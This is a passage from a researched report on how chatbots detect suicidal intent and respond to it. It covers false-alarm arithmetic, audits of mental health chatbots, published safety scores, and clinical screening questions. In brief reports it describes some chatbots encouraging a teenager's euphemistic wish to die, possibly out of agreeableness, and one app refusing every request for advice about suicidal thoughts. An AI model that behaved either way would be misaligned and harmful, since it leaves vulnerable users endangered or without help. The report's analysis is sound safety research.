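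The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The starting odds are 1 to 666, and the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. The odds after an alarm are therefore 90 to 666, or a probability of 12%.

| Specificity | True alarms per week | False alarms per week | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2 million | 44.9 million | 3% |
| 99% | 1.2 million | 9.0 million | 12% |
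| 99.9% | 1.2 million | 0.9 million | 57% |
| 99.99% | 1.2 million | 0.09 million | 93% |

Better sensitivity would barely change these percentages. If the classifier with 99% specificity found every true case, its positive predictive value would rise only from 12% to 13%.

A classifier that judges single messages needs even higher specificity, because it can be wrong about each user many times. If someone who isn't suicidal sends 50 messages a week and the classifier has a specificity of 99.9% per message, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is about 5% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), assuming that errors are independent. In practice, errors probably cluster among people who write crime fiction or joke about death, so fewer users would trigger a false alarm.

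In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The clinicians, who didn't know how a language model had rated the conversations, found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. The model had flagged all six and five others, so its specificity was 99.2%, but only 55% of its alarms were right. With only 11 alarms, the true share could plausibly be from 23% to 83%. True cases made up 1% of these conversations, as one might expect in a mental health app. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.15%, about 15% of alarms would be right.

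A stricter cutoff can make alarms more reliable. The model read each conversation four times. In September 2025, clinicians checked 276 conversations that the model had flagged at least once and Ash's own safety classifier had missed, and 45 (16%) were true cases. In December, the cutoff rose to at least three flags, and 35 of 68 (51%) were true cases. A stricter cutoff usually misses more people, but in this audit none of the 318 September conversations flagged only once or twice was a true case in which the user had received no crisis resources.

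### How firm is the 0.15%?

The 0.15% figure itself comes from a detector. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of these conversations, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease.

The estimate implies a limit on the detector's false positive rate. With a specificity of 99%, the detector would flag about 1% of users even if nobody were suicidal, nearly seven times the reported share. If 0.15% is the share of users flagged, the specificity must be at least 99.85%. Many of the flags could still be wrong. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag 0.15% of users (1.35 million people) if the true share were only 0.056% (about 500,000).

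The true number could also be higher, because the estimate covers only explicit indicators and leaves out people who hint at their intent or hide it. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected for either kind of error, and warns that its estimates may change materially.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer rate. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, from November 2026, still cites the 0.15%. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports that ChatGPT had grown to 1.2 billion weekly users by November 2026. At the old rate, that would be 1.8 million people a week, but both the users and the chatbot may have changed since OpenAI measured it. Other companies' figures would help only if they counted the same thing. McBain and colleagues proposed in August 2026 that researchers report crisis conversations separately from requests for clinical help and from general emotional talk,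 according to epocrates, a medical news and reference service.

### Stated intent and death

Detecting that someone has stated an intention to die is much easier than predicting who will die. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) gives an American suicide rate of 14.2 per 100,000 people in 2022 and says 5.2% of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide. That is roughly 370 people with serious thoughts for every death.

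If ChatGPT's users died by suicide at the American rate, about 2,500 out of 900 million would die each week. If a program could identify them in advance with the same 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only about one alarm in 4,000 would be right.

Real predictions are far less accurate than that. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance, and that prediction had not improved over that time. Most of the studies tested one factor at a time over long periods, so the result is weaker evidence about combinations of recent signs.

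Suicidal ideation is a better predictor of suicide than most, but still a weak one. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues pooled 71 studies in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (2019) and found that the odds of later suicide were 3.4 times as high among people who had expressed suicidal ideation as among those who had not. As a test for later suicide, ideation had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86%. Outside psychiatric settings, 0.3% of people who expressed ideation later died by suicide, compared with 3.9% among current and former psychiatric patients.

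These figures may understate the immediate danger when someone sends a suicidal message. Many of the studies followed people for years after a single assessment, but suicidal thoughts can change within days. Some people who disclosed suicidal thoughts also received treatment, which may have prevented some deaths.

Prediction remains poor even with larger datasets and machine learning. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies, most of which used health records. More than half of the people who later died by suicide or needed treatment for self-harm had been classified as low-risk. About 6% of those classified as high-risk died by suicide.

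A chatbot can respond well without making this kind of prediction. Someone who writes "I am going to kill myself" needs help even if, like most people who have such thoughts, they would have survived. But a company shouldn't claim that a classifier that recognises such statements can predict suicide, or treat an unflagged user as safe.

### People who deny suicidal thoughts

McHugh and colleagues' sensitivity of 41% means that 59% of the people who died had not expressed suicidal ideation when researchers or clinicians assessed them. Some were not yet suicidal, and others may have hidden suicidal thoughts or never been asked about them directly.

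People can also deny suicidal thoughts shortly before they die by suicide. *Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) examined the records of 76 patients who died by suicide in hospital or soon after leaving. Among patients whose records covered the question, 78% had denied suicidal thoughts the last time they spoke about them. As psychiatric inpatients, they may have had a particular reason for denial, such as wanting to go home. The study also can't show how often patients who survived gave the same answer, so it isn't evidence that denial is a warning sign.

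In the pooled figures, not expressing suicidal ideation lowers the odds of later suicide by only about a third. Among people who later died by suicide, 59% had expressed no ideation, compared with 86% of those who did not die by suicide, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.59 / 0.86 ≈ 0.69.

The 1959 study, in which 69% of people who died had told someone of their intent, counted what people told anyone, including family and friends, while most of the later evidence concerns what they told professionals. This difference may explain why the study seems to conflict with the results above. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she kept from her therapist, so a chatbot can receive a disclosure that a clinician doesn't. Her case doesn't show how often this happens, and other users may hide their intent from a chatbot too.

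### What each mistake costs

At 90% sensitivity, the classifier in the example would miss 135,000 users with signs of suicidal intent every week. Most would survive the week, but for some the missed message could be the last chance for anyone to intervene. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of failures that have already occurred. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists the alerts' failure rate among the things the public doesn't know.

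How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens next. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, studied alarms that led to a call from a clinician. In the second phase of their study, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety used a chatbot called Sona. Clinicians received an alert if a user reported thoughts of death or self-harm on a questionnaire, or if a classifier detected suicidal thoughts or imminent harm in a chat.

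Over 30 days, 172 users triggered at least one alert. Clinicians typically tried to contact them within minutes but reached only 73 (42%). They completed 71 assessments, some of them with the same person. Thirty found neither recent suicidal thoughts nor a past attempt, 40 found one or the other but no current suicidal thoughts, and only one found current suicidal thoughts.

The 30 negative assessments don't give a false alarm rate for chat detection, because 50 of the 71 assessments followed a questionnaire answer. Some people's suicidal thoughts may also have passed before the call, and others may have denied having them when speaking to a stranger.

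The one person with current suicidal thoughts described concrete plans by text message but declined to make a safety plan. The clinician couldn't reach the emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Police visited, and the person denied suicidal intent. It is impossible to know whether the visit prevented a death, interrupted a passing crisis or made the person less willing to disclose suicidal thoughts in the future.

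Seven users who had triggered alerts gave interviews. Several valued the contact, but many were surprised by it, and one was uncomfortable giving emergency contacts' numbers to an unexpected caller. All seven had joined a study in which they were warned that a clinician might call, so their views are weak evidence of how someone who chose a chatbot to avoid people would react.

Such users often fear what would follow if they told someone, so they may be the ones who stop talking after a false alarm. Of the 99 Sona users whom clinicians never reached, 55 chatted with Sona again after the day of their first alert. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the alerts drove away any of the other 44.

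OpenAI has weighed these harms differently for police referrals and for alerts to parents. In September 2025, it told reporters that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). But when a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, it notifies the parent if human reviewers see signs of acute distress. In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI acknowledges that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, but argues that silence would be worse. That is reasonable for many families, though an alert could harm a teenager whose parents are part of the problem.

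False alarms can also cause missed cases by taking up reviewers' time, because a person in danger may have to wait while reviewers check several people who aren't. In the example with 99% specificity, the classifier flags 10.2 million users a week. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each, the company would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the messages it has to read.

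### When many false alarms are acceptable

Suppose an action does an amount of good B for a suicidal user and an amount of harm C to a user who isn't suicidal. Acting on an alarm does more good than harm on average if:

positive predictive value × B > (1 − positive predictive value) × C

At a positive predictive value of 12%, B has to be more than about 7.4 times C. A gentle question probably meets that condition easily, because most people can answer it in a few seconds. A police visit may not, because it can frighten or humiliate someone who was never in danger. A classifier that is accurate enough to justify a gentle question may therefore be far too inaccurate to justify a police visit.

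Asking users about suicidal thoughts also works as a second test. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of suicidal users and 2% of the others would answer yes. After an alarm that is right 12% of the time, a yes would raise the probability that the user is suicidal to about 80%, enough to justify a much stronger response. A no would lower it only to about 5%, still some 35 times the base rate, so the chatbot should stay attentive.

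However, even a minor response has drawbacks when a company repeats it nine million times a week. People who are grieving or writing fiction may tire of the question, and suicidal users may learn which words trigger it. Low cutoffs also don't make up for poor recognition. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites research in which chatbots sometimes offered crisis resources in lower-risk situations but missed more obvious cases of high risk.

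Context can reduce both errors because it changes the starting odds. If one in ten users who disclosed suicidal thoughts last week showed signs of intent this week, an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 90 would be right about 91% of the time, rather than 12%. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry serious safety concerns from one conversation to another for a limited time. These notes reduce users' privacy, and a false alarm recorded in one could make the next false alarm look more convincing.

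## How do chatbots detect suicidal intent now, and how well?

The notes that carry a safety concern from one ChatGPT conversation to the next are part of a larger detection system, which OpenAI has described in several documents since 2025. The company's published scores mostly measure whether ChatGPT's replies followed OpenAI's policies, not what share of suicidal users ChatGPT recognised. Independent researchers have tested chatbots from several companies, but usually with messages they wrote themselves. All example messages in this section are invented.

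### What the systems look for

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages (one in 2,000) contained either explicit signs that a user was planning or intending suicide or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The company writes detailed guides that describe the features of such conversations and what good and bad replies look like. It reviews its definitions with outside experts, then uses the guides to train the model and measure its replies. The public document explains this process but doesn't list the signs.

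ChatGPT also takes context into account. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained the model to reinterpret a request in light of the user's earlier messages in the conversation. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes notes that carry a concern into later conversations. OpenAI says in a statement on community safety that it considers context because a single message, like Ruth's question about the car, can seem harmless when the wider pattern is worrying.

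When ChatGPT recognises a risk, it may try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or direct the user to a helpline. OpenAI also moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model. Users can name a trusted person for ChatGPT to contact, though the setting is hard to find, according to Chatterjee (2026) in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*.

Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, has two detectors. The conversational model gives out crisis information when it detects a risk, and a separate classifier checks the user's messages without access to the model's replies. Stamatis and colleagues explain that the classifier first uses a fast program to flag anything that might be relevant, then uses a slower language model to weed out false alarms. If the classifier confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. When a user answers only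 "yes" to the model's question about suicidal thoughts, the classifier has very little information, but the conversational model has the question as context.

Sona's system is the closest to the coding of suicide notes. Glasner and colleagues instructed the chatbot to respond to any direct disclosure, and to ask a direct safety question when indirect signs occurred together. The signs they list are hopelessness, perceived burdensomeness, veiled references to not being alive, giving possessions away, sudden calm after depression, and social withdrawal. After each conversation, a classifier based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reads the whole transcript and summaries of up to five earlier conversations, but the summaries can't trigger an alert unless the current conversation also contains evidence.

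Coders also look for hopelessness and burdensomeness in notes. Giving possessions away resembles the practical instructions in notes, veiled references to not being alive can resemble a farewell, and social withdrawal is related to thwarted belongingness. The list sensibly leaves out apology and love, which do little to distinguish genuine notes from simulated ones. Sudden calm has no equivalent in note coding because a coder with a single text can't see a change of mood.

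Requiring a combination of signs reduces false alarms but can miss people who show only one. For example, if someone writes only "They'd manage better without me", Sona's instructions wouldn't necessarily lead it to ask about suicide, even though a gentle question would do little harm.

OpenAI credits psychiatrists and psychologists, including specialists in forensic psychology, with helping to design its system, but doesn't mention research on suicide notes in its October 2025 or May 2026 document. Glasner and colleagues don't explain where Sona's list came from. It includes hopelessness and burdensomeness, but these are also prominent in theories of suicide and in research on patients, so their inclusion isn't evidence that the designers drew on notes.

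*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic and xAI publish the standing instructions they give to the Claude and Grok apps, while OpenAI and Meta don't publish theirs. But researchers usually can't tell whether a reply came from the model's training, its instructions or a separate filter.

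### What the published scores measure

The October 2025 version of GPT-5 followed OpenAI's guidelines in 91% of its replies on a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the version it replaced. A program graded these replies. Clinicians who compared 630 replies found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

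However, OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time across its mental health categories. If each clinician approved half of the replies, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so these figures would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. With a compliance score of 91%, the model therefore follows OpenAI's definition of a good reply more often than clinicians agree on whether a reply is good.

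OpenAI reports a similar result in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, its document on the model's safety. On conversations about the intent to self-harm, the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 between the August and October versions. The score is the share of replies without content that OpenAI's policies prohibit, so a reply could pass even if the model had not detected the intent. For example, if a user writes, "They'd manage better without me," and the chatbot offers tips for resigning from a committee, the reply may break no rule even if the user is suicidal.

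The scores from May 2026 are closer to what detection requires, because they come from conversations in which the danger became clear only gradually. Safe responses improved by 50% in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, they improved by 39% across several conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, but if safe responses rose by half in the first test, they must have started at 67% or less, or they would have ended above 100%. For the second test, the highest possible starting rate is 72%. Before the update, the model therefore failed at least a third of the first test and more than a quarter of the second.

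These failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chooses conversations that are difficult for its models. In the system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes its tests as close to a worst case, typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. The tests are useful for comparing one version with the next, but neither document gives the sensitivity or specificity of OpenAI's detection in real conversations.

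Glasner and colleagues do report both detections and false alarms for Sona's classifier, which they tested on conversations labelled by four clinical experts. It flagged all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of the 309 others. But those 309 contained neither a confirmed crisis nor any sign serious enough for an alert. The researchers left out the conversations in between, where a classifier would probably make most of its mistakes.

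### Direct answers to risky questions

Much of the independent research tests whether chatbots answer requests for information that could be dangerous, rather than how well they detect suicidal intent. In a 2025 study in *Psychiatric Services*, McBain and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question, from very low (such as a question about national statistics) to very high. The researchers put each question to each chatbot 100 times, which produced 9,000 responses.

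According to Elbarbary and colleagues' summary of the results, ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and none of the three chatbots directly answered a very-high-risk one. HealthDay reports that the odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- or high-risk questions did not differ significantly from those for very-low-risk ones. Newer models have since replaced all three.

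Cantor and colleagues, who include McBain, repeated the test in March 2026 with five newer models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. They asked each model every question 100 times through its company's consumer app and 100 times through its application programming interface (API), which developers use to build products with the model. The table shows how often the answers were direct. The shares for the three lower levels come from adding up the paper's results for individual questions.

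| Risk of answering | API | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 99% |
| Low | 100% | 98% |
| Medium | 87% | 71% |
| High | 80% | 48% |
| Very high | 25% | 5% |

The apps were much more cautious than the APIs with the riskiest questions, so a good result for an app is weak evidence that a game or homework helper built on the same model would do well. Gemini was an exception. It gave direct answers slightly more often in the app (77%) than through the API (71%).

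The 2026 apps also distinguished between levels of risk that the 2025 chatbots had not, giving direct answers steadily less often as the risk rose. But newer models were not always safer at the highest level. Claude's app still gave no direct answers to the six very-high-risk questions, while ChatGPT's answered them directly 6% of the time and Gemini's 14%. Nearly all of Gemini's direct answers were to a single question.

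Other results show that progress has been uneven. On a separate set of prompts about self-harm and suicide, Stamatis and colleagues found harmful content in 12% of responses from GPT-5, 44% from GPT-5.1 and 29% from GPT-5.2. They tested these models through the API, so ChatGPT users may have seen less harmful content. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, whose own chatbot produced harmful content in 0.4% of its responses to the same prompts.

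None of these figures measures detection, because a model can refuse a question when its topic is forbidden, without assessing whether the person asking is suicidal. Cantor and colleagues also warn that refusing requests for advice about suicidal thoughts can do harm. Grok's app gave a direct answer to none of 200 such requests, whether about the user's own thoughts or someone else's, although the model gave one every time through the API.

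The share of answers that mention crisis help is better evidence that a model has detected a possible risk. Apps included a referral in 74% of their direct answers to high- and very-high-risk questions, and APIs in 64%.

Only one of the high-risk questions closely resembles a theme from suicide notes. In it, the user asks whether suicide can be justified and says they feel they have run out of options, much like Ruth's "There is nothing left to try". The Claude, Grok and Llama apps answered this question directly 3% of the time, the ChatGPT app 34% and the Gemini app 52%. It is hard to know which result is best, because a direct answer might be a thoughtful argument for staying alive and an indirect one might be a stock message with a phone number.

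### Crisis banners and alerts to parents

A banner or an alert is easier to score than a reply, because it either appears or doesn't. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the banner in ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote seven scenarios about people with suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, with and without medical findings such as blood tests. They also varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and collected 224 responses in total.

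The banner, which links to the 988 crisis line, appeared for only 4 of the 14 vignettes and never appeared in any variant of the other ten. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses without test results, but in none when the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on whether someone with suicidal thoughts needs a crisis line. The added text may have made the message look like a routine medical query.

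Ramaswamy and colleagues also conclude that the banner was less likely to appear when the patient had a specific method in mind, when it should have been more likely. This conclusion is less certain, because the banner appeared for one of the six vignettes with a method and, by subtraction, three of the other eight. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The test took place between 9 and 11 January 2026, four months before OpenAI announced its work on context, and used a system based on GPT-5 mini. In the scenario above, ChatGPT Health advised the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours whether or not the banner appeared, so a missing banner doesn't mean that it ignored the suicidal thoughts. The reply and the banner can fail separately, so a company needs to test both.

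The Youth AI Safety Institute published more recent evidence in October 2026, in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts in all, using the same set before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals the testers considered necessary. This figure covers several mental health conditions, so the rate for suicidal messages alone could be higher or lower.

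The testers also explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute infers that the system responds to accumulated history rather than the severity of what a teenager writes.

That is plausible, but human reviewers decide whether to alert a parent, so the classifier may have flagged the messages and the reviewers may have been too slow or suspected a test. Whatever the cause, the result is worrying, because somebody should act when a teenager writes "I'm going to kill myself tonight", even if the account is new and has no history.

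Age detection comes first, and it can fail. OpenAI uses a model to estimate users' ages and gives minors the stricter version of ChatGPT. The institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and later told ChatGPT they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age, but the accounts never switched to the teenage version.

### Indirect statements and long conversations

Chatbots have become much better at responding to plain statements such as "I want to end my life." *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review by staff of the American service Crisis Text Line, reports significant improvement over earlier models in simulated conversations with teenagers. Chatbots still handle indirect statements less well. In one study in the review, they responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to prompts that implied a risk without stating it, for example by combining a recent setback with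 a request that could be innocent.

Euphemisms cause similar problems. Researchers posing as a teenage girl told several chatbots that she wanted to join her AI friends in eternity, and 30% of the chatbots supported the idea. A person would probably have asked what she meant. Those chatbots may have failed to understand her, because a chatbot that recognised her meaning should not have encouraged her. They may also tend to agree with users.

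Teenagers also ask about themselves by asking about a friend. In *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots in 2023 and 2024 with casual messages about a suicidal friend who had attempted suicide before. In 2023, ChatGPT 3.5, Bing Chat and Google's Bard all gave a hotline number, but only Bing Chat gave 988. The later chatbots gave fuller answers and emphasised 988 more. All of these models are now out of date. The messages were also explicit that the friend was suicidal, so they were a better test of whether a chatbot could help a worried friend than of whether it could detect a hidden disclosure.

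In long conversations, the results depend on whether the user makes an explicit request. OpenAI reports that its October 2025 models remained more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, and the accompanying chart covers requests for instructions for self-harm or suicide. In the later tests where risk emerged gradually, the model's success rate before the May 2026 update was at most 67%. The tests differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with explicit requests being easier to recognise. The Crisis Text Line review also found that chatbots struggled when warning signs were spread over several messages, and it cites a study in which unsafe content increased as conversations went on.

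Newer models seem to do better here too. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. This result covers several kinds of harm, so it doesn't show how much better the model has become at recognising suicidal intent.

Two early studies by Elyoseph and Levkovich tested ChatGPT on two themes from suicide notes, perceived burdensomeness and thwarted belongingness. They varied the levels of both in descriptions of a hypothetical patient and compared ChatGPT's assessments with those of mental health professionals. According to Elbarbary and colleagues, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT consistently underestimated the risk of a suicide attempt in the first study. In the second study, ChatGPT-3.5 again did worse than the professionals. GPT-4's estimates of the chance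 of an attempt were close to theirs, but it rated suicidal thoughts and psychological pain too high.

Both models are long out of date, and a current model might do much better. Repeating the studies with one would be easy, but they don't test the hardest part of detection. The vignette states that the patient feels like a burden, while a chatbot has to infer this from a remark such as "At least my sister won't have to drive me everywhere." The professionals' ratings are also only opinions about a hypothetical patient, so they can't be checked against what happened.

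Few tests score recognition separately from the response. *Large language models for late-life depression* (2026) did, using cases of depression in older people. ChatGPT recognised all the warning signs in 48 of 60 responses, Gemini in 42, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 34. They gave complete crisis responses much less often, in 12, 8 and 4 of 30 respectively. The two sets of responses differed in size, so we can't tell how often a chatbot recognised the danger and still gave incomplete help. But a test that scores only the final reply may count a failure in the response as a failure of detection.

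### Scripted and real messages

Nearly all of these results come from messages that researchers wrote. Such scripts allow fair comparisons because every model receives the same words, but they can also make performance look better or worse than it is in real use.

Scripted tests may overstate how well a chatbot performs if the scripts are clearer than real messages. A researcher testing the response to suicidal thoughts will usually make sure the message expresses them, and will leave out unrelated requests, such as help with a CV, that might come before it in a real conversation. Tests can also become too easy. Stamatis and colleagues found that Ash and six general-purpose models all had nearly perfect scores on two published sets of prompts about self-harm and suicide, including one designed to put pressure on safeguards. Those tests can no longer show which model is safer. Companies may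 also train on published prompts, deliberately or not.

Using a language model to play the user gives longer conversations, but Stamatis and colleagues point out that simulated users tend to be unrealistically agreeable. A real user may ignore a question about safety, change the subject or stop typing.

Scripted tests can also overstate how often chatbots fail, because researchers often choose the hardest cases. Putting a dangerous question to a chatbot 100 times shows how the model handles that question, but not how often suicidal users ask it.

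The same script can give very different results for the same model. Stamatis and colleagues used the 30 questions from the *Psychiatric Services* study and found that Gemini 3 Flash answered directly 22% of the time through the API. Cantor and colleagues reported 71% for the preview version. The gap also appeared on very-low-risk questions (53% against 100%), so it probably has less to do with suicide than with the settings or how each team defined a direct answer. Scores from two papers can't be reliably compared without checking these details.

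The audit of 20,000 real conversations with Ash avoids some of these problems because the users wrote for their own purposes. In September 2025, Ash's classifier missed the 45 true cases described earlier but caught 300 other conversations that the audit's language model had flagged. Even if all 300 were true cases, the classifier missed 45 of 345, or 13%. The same calculation for December gives 35 of 191, or 18%.

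In 77 of these 80 missed cases, the conversational model had given the user crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. This is good evidence for using two detectors that work differently. The classifier used only the user's text and relied heavily on explicit wording, so it missed messages whose meaning depended on something the user had explained earlier. A conversational model that retains the explanation is more likely to interpret them correctly.

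But the audit can't show how many cases both the language model and the classifier missed, since clinicians did not read those conversations. The random sample of 600 conversations addresses this problem. It contained six true cases; the language model flagged all of them, and Ash gave crisis resources in each. But with so few cases, the model's true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. The users had also chosen a mental health app, where people may describe their feelings more openly than they would while asking ChatGPT for help with work.

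No comparable public audit of a general-purpose chatbot exists. The Crisis Text Line review found almost no research on how well consumer chatbots detect suicide risk in live conversations, and no study of real conversations between teenagers and chatbots. OpenAI's prevalence estimates show that it already measures suicidal content in real use. To measure sensitivity as well, it would need clinicians to read a sample that includes conversations its system did not flag. At a rate of one user in 667, a purely random sample would have to be very large to contain enough true cases. The clinicians would therefore need to read a larger share of the conversations that nearly triggered a flag and weight the results accordingly.

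## How should a chatbot respond to each signal?

A chatbot that recognises suicidal intent still has to decide how to reply. Coding suicide notes can't show whether a question, an argument or a phone number would have helped the writers, because those who wrote genuine notes died without getting a reply. Better evidence comes from research on asking about suicide, trials of safety planning, and accounts by people who once wanted to die and are still alive, though very little of it concerns chatbots. All example messages and replies in this section are invented.

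### Does asking about suicide do harm?

Two meta-analyses found no significant harm from asking people about suicide, despite a common worry that a direct question might give someone the idea or make existing thoughts worse. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues pooled eight studies that compared people who were asked about suicide or self-harm with people who weren't. They found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts and behaviour, self-harm or distress, but they want more trials with a low risk of bias before drawing a firm conclusion. The other meta-analysis, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, covered 13 articles.

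In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) found that, across 18 studies, participants had slightly weaker suicidal thoughts after answering questions about suicide or seeing related material. The improvement was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. The questions may not have caused all of it, because people who join a study at a bad time often feel better later whatever the researchers do.

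A chatbot might ask the same person many times, so studies that question people repeatedly on their phones are also relevant. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* compared two groups over 14 days. One was asked about suicidal thoughts, and the other about bad experiences, with no mention of suicide. The groups did not differ in suicidal thoughts, attempts or self-harm. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* found no overall worsening over four weeks, though a few participants gave negative feedback. The National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* also reports no link between repeated screening and harm in children aged 8 to 12.

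Averages can hide bad reactions in a few people. In *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, some participants at particularly high risk said the surveys had intensified or even triggered suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within a few hours, and nobody reported that it led to planning or suicidal behaviour. But the researchers had told participants to stop if the surveys became too much. A chatbot should probably also tell users they can stop, and avoid repeating a question they have just answered.

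These participants had also agreed to take part in research on suicide, and someone who came to a chatbot for help with a CV may react differently. Still, the evidence that asking about suicide is safe is much better than any evidence that avoiding the subject is safe.

A chatbot also has good reason to ask about suicidal thoughts, because people often don't volunteer them. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* used people's written answers to estimate how much support they needed. Adding an explicit question about suicidality significantly improved the estimates. Part of the gain came from the study's design, because the therapists' ratings used as the standard also took suicidality into account.

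The wording of a chatbot's questions also matters. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* cites earlier research in which the phrasing of doctors' questions biased patients' answers. "You're not thinking of doing anything silly, are you?" is vague and makes "no" the easy answer. "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" is more specific and less leading.

*Does Suicide Risk Screening…Actually Reduce Suicide?* (Smith, 2023) summarises a review in which screening did not reduce suicidal thoughts or attempts and may have increased attempts, though the evidence was very limited. Asking alone does not treat suicidal thoughts, so any benefit from a chatbot's question will depend largely on how the chatbot responds to the answer.

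### The order of the Columbia questions

Clinicians already have a widely used sequence of questions. The screening version of Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026) moves from a passive wish to concrete preparation:

| Question | What it asks about | A message that may already answer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A wish to be dead or not wake up | "I'd be happy if I didn't wake up tomorrow." |
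| 2 | Thoughts of killing oneself | "I keep thinking about killing myself." |
| 3 | Thoughts about how one might do it | "I've thought about how I would do it." |
| 4 | Some intention of acting on the thoughts | "I think I'm really going to do it." |
| 5 | A worked-out plan that the person intends to carry out | "I've planned my suicide for Friday." |
| 6 | Anything the person has done or prepared in order to end their life | "I've written the letters for after I'm dead." |

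The interviewer asks everyone the first two questions. If the answer to the second is no, the interviewer skips to the sixth. A denial therefore doesn't end the interview, which is sensible because many people deny suicidal thoughts shortly before they die.

The scale's sixth question is the one most closely linked to suicide notes, because its examples of preparation include writing a note, as well as giving away valuables and writing a will. By that standard, asking a chatbot to write a suicide note is arguably preparation too. The interviewer then asks whether the preparation took place in the past three months, and the scale's triage guide treats a yes as high risk.

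A chatbot would have to adapt the sequence. A user who writes "I've planned my suicide for Friday" has already answered most of the questions, and starting again with the one about not waking up would suggest that the chatbot had ignored the message. For the third question, a yes or no is enough. The chatbot doesn't need to discuss a method, except to help the person get away from anything they might use.

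Six questions in a row can also feel like filling out a form. Lohani's *Collaboration matters* cites research suggesting that patients disclose more about a crisis and rate the clinician as more empathetic in a therapeutic-style assessment than in a structured interview, though no controlled trial had compared the two. A chatbot could get some of the benefits of both by asking the questions in order but responding to each answer before asking the next.

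In follow-up studies, people whose answers indicated more severe suicidal thoughts were more likely to attempt suicide later, but the association was only moderate. A chatbot can use the answers to help decide how urgently to act, but not to conclude that someone is safe.

### Letting the theme shape the next question

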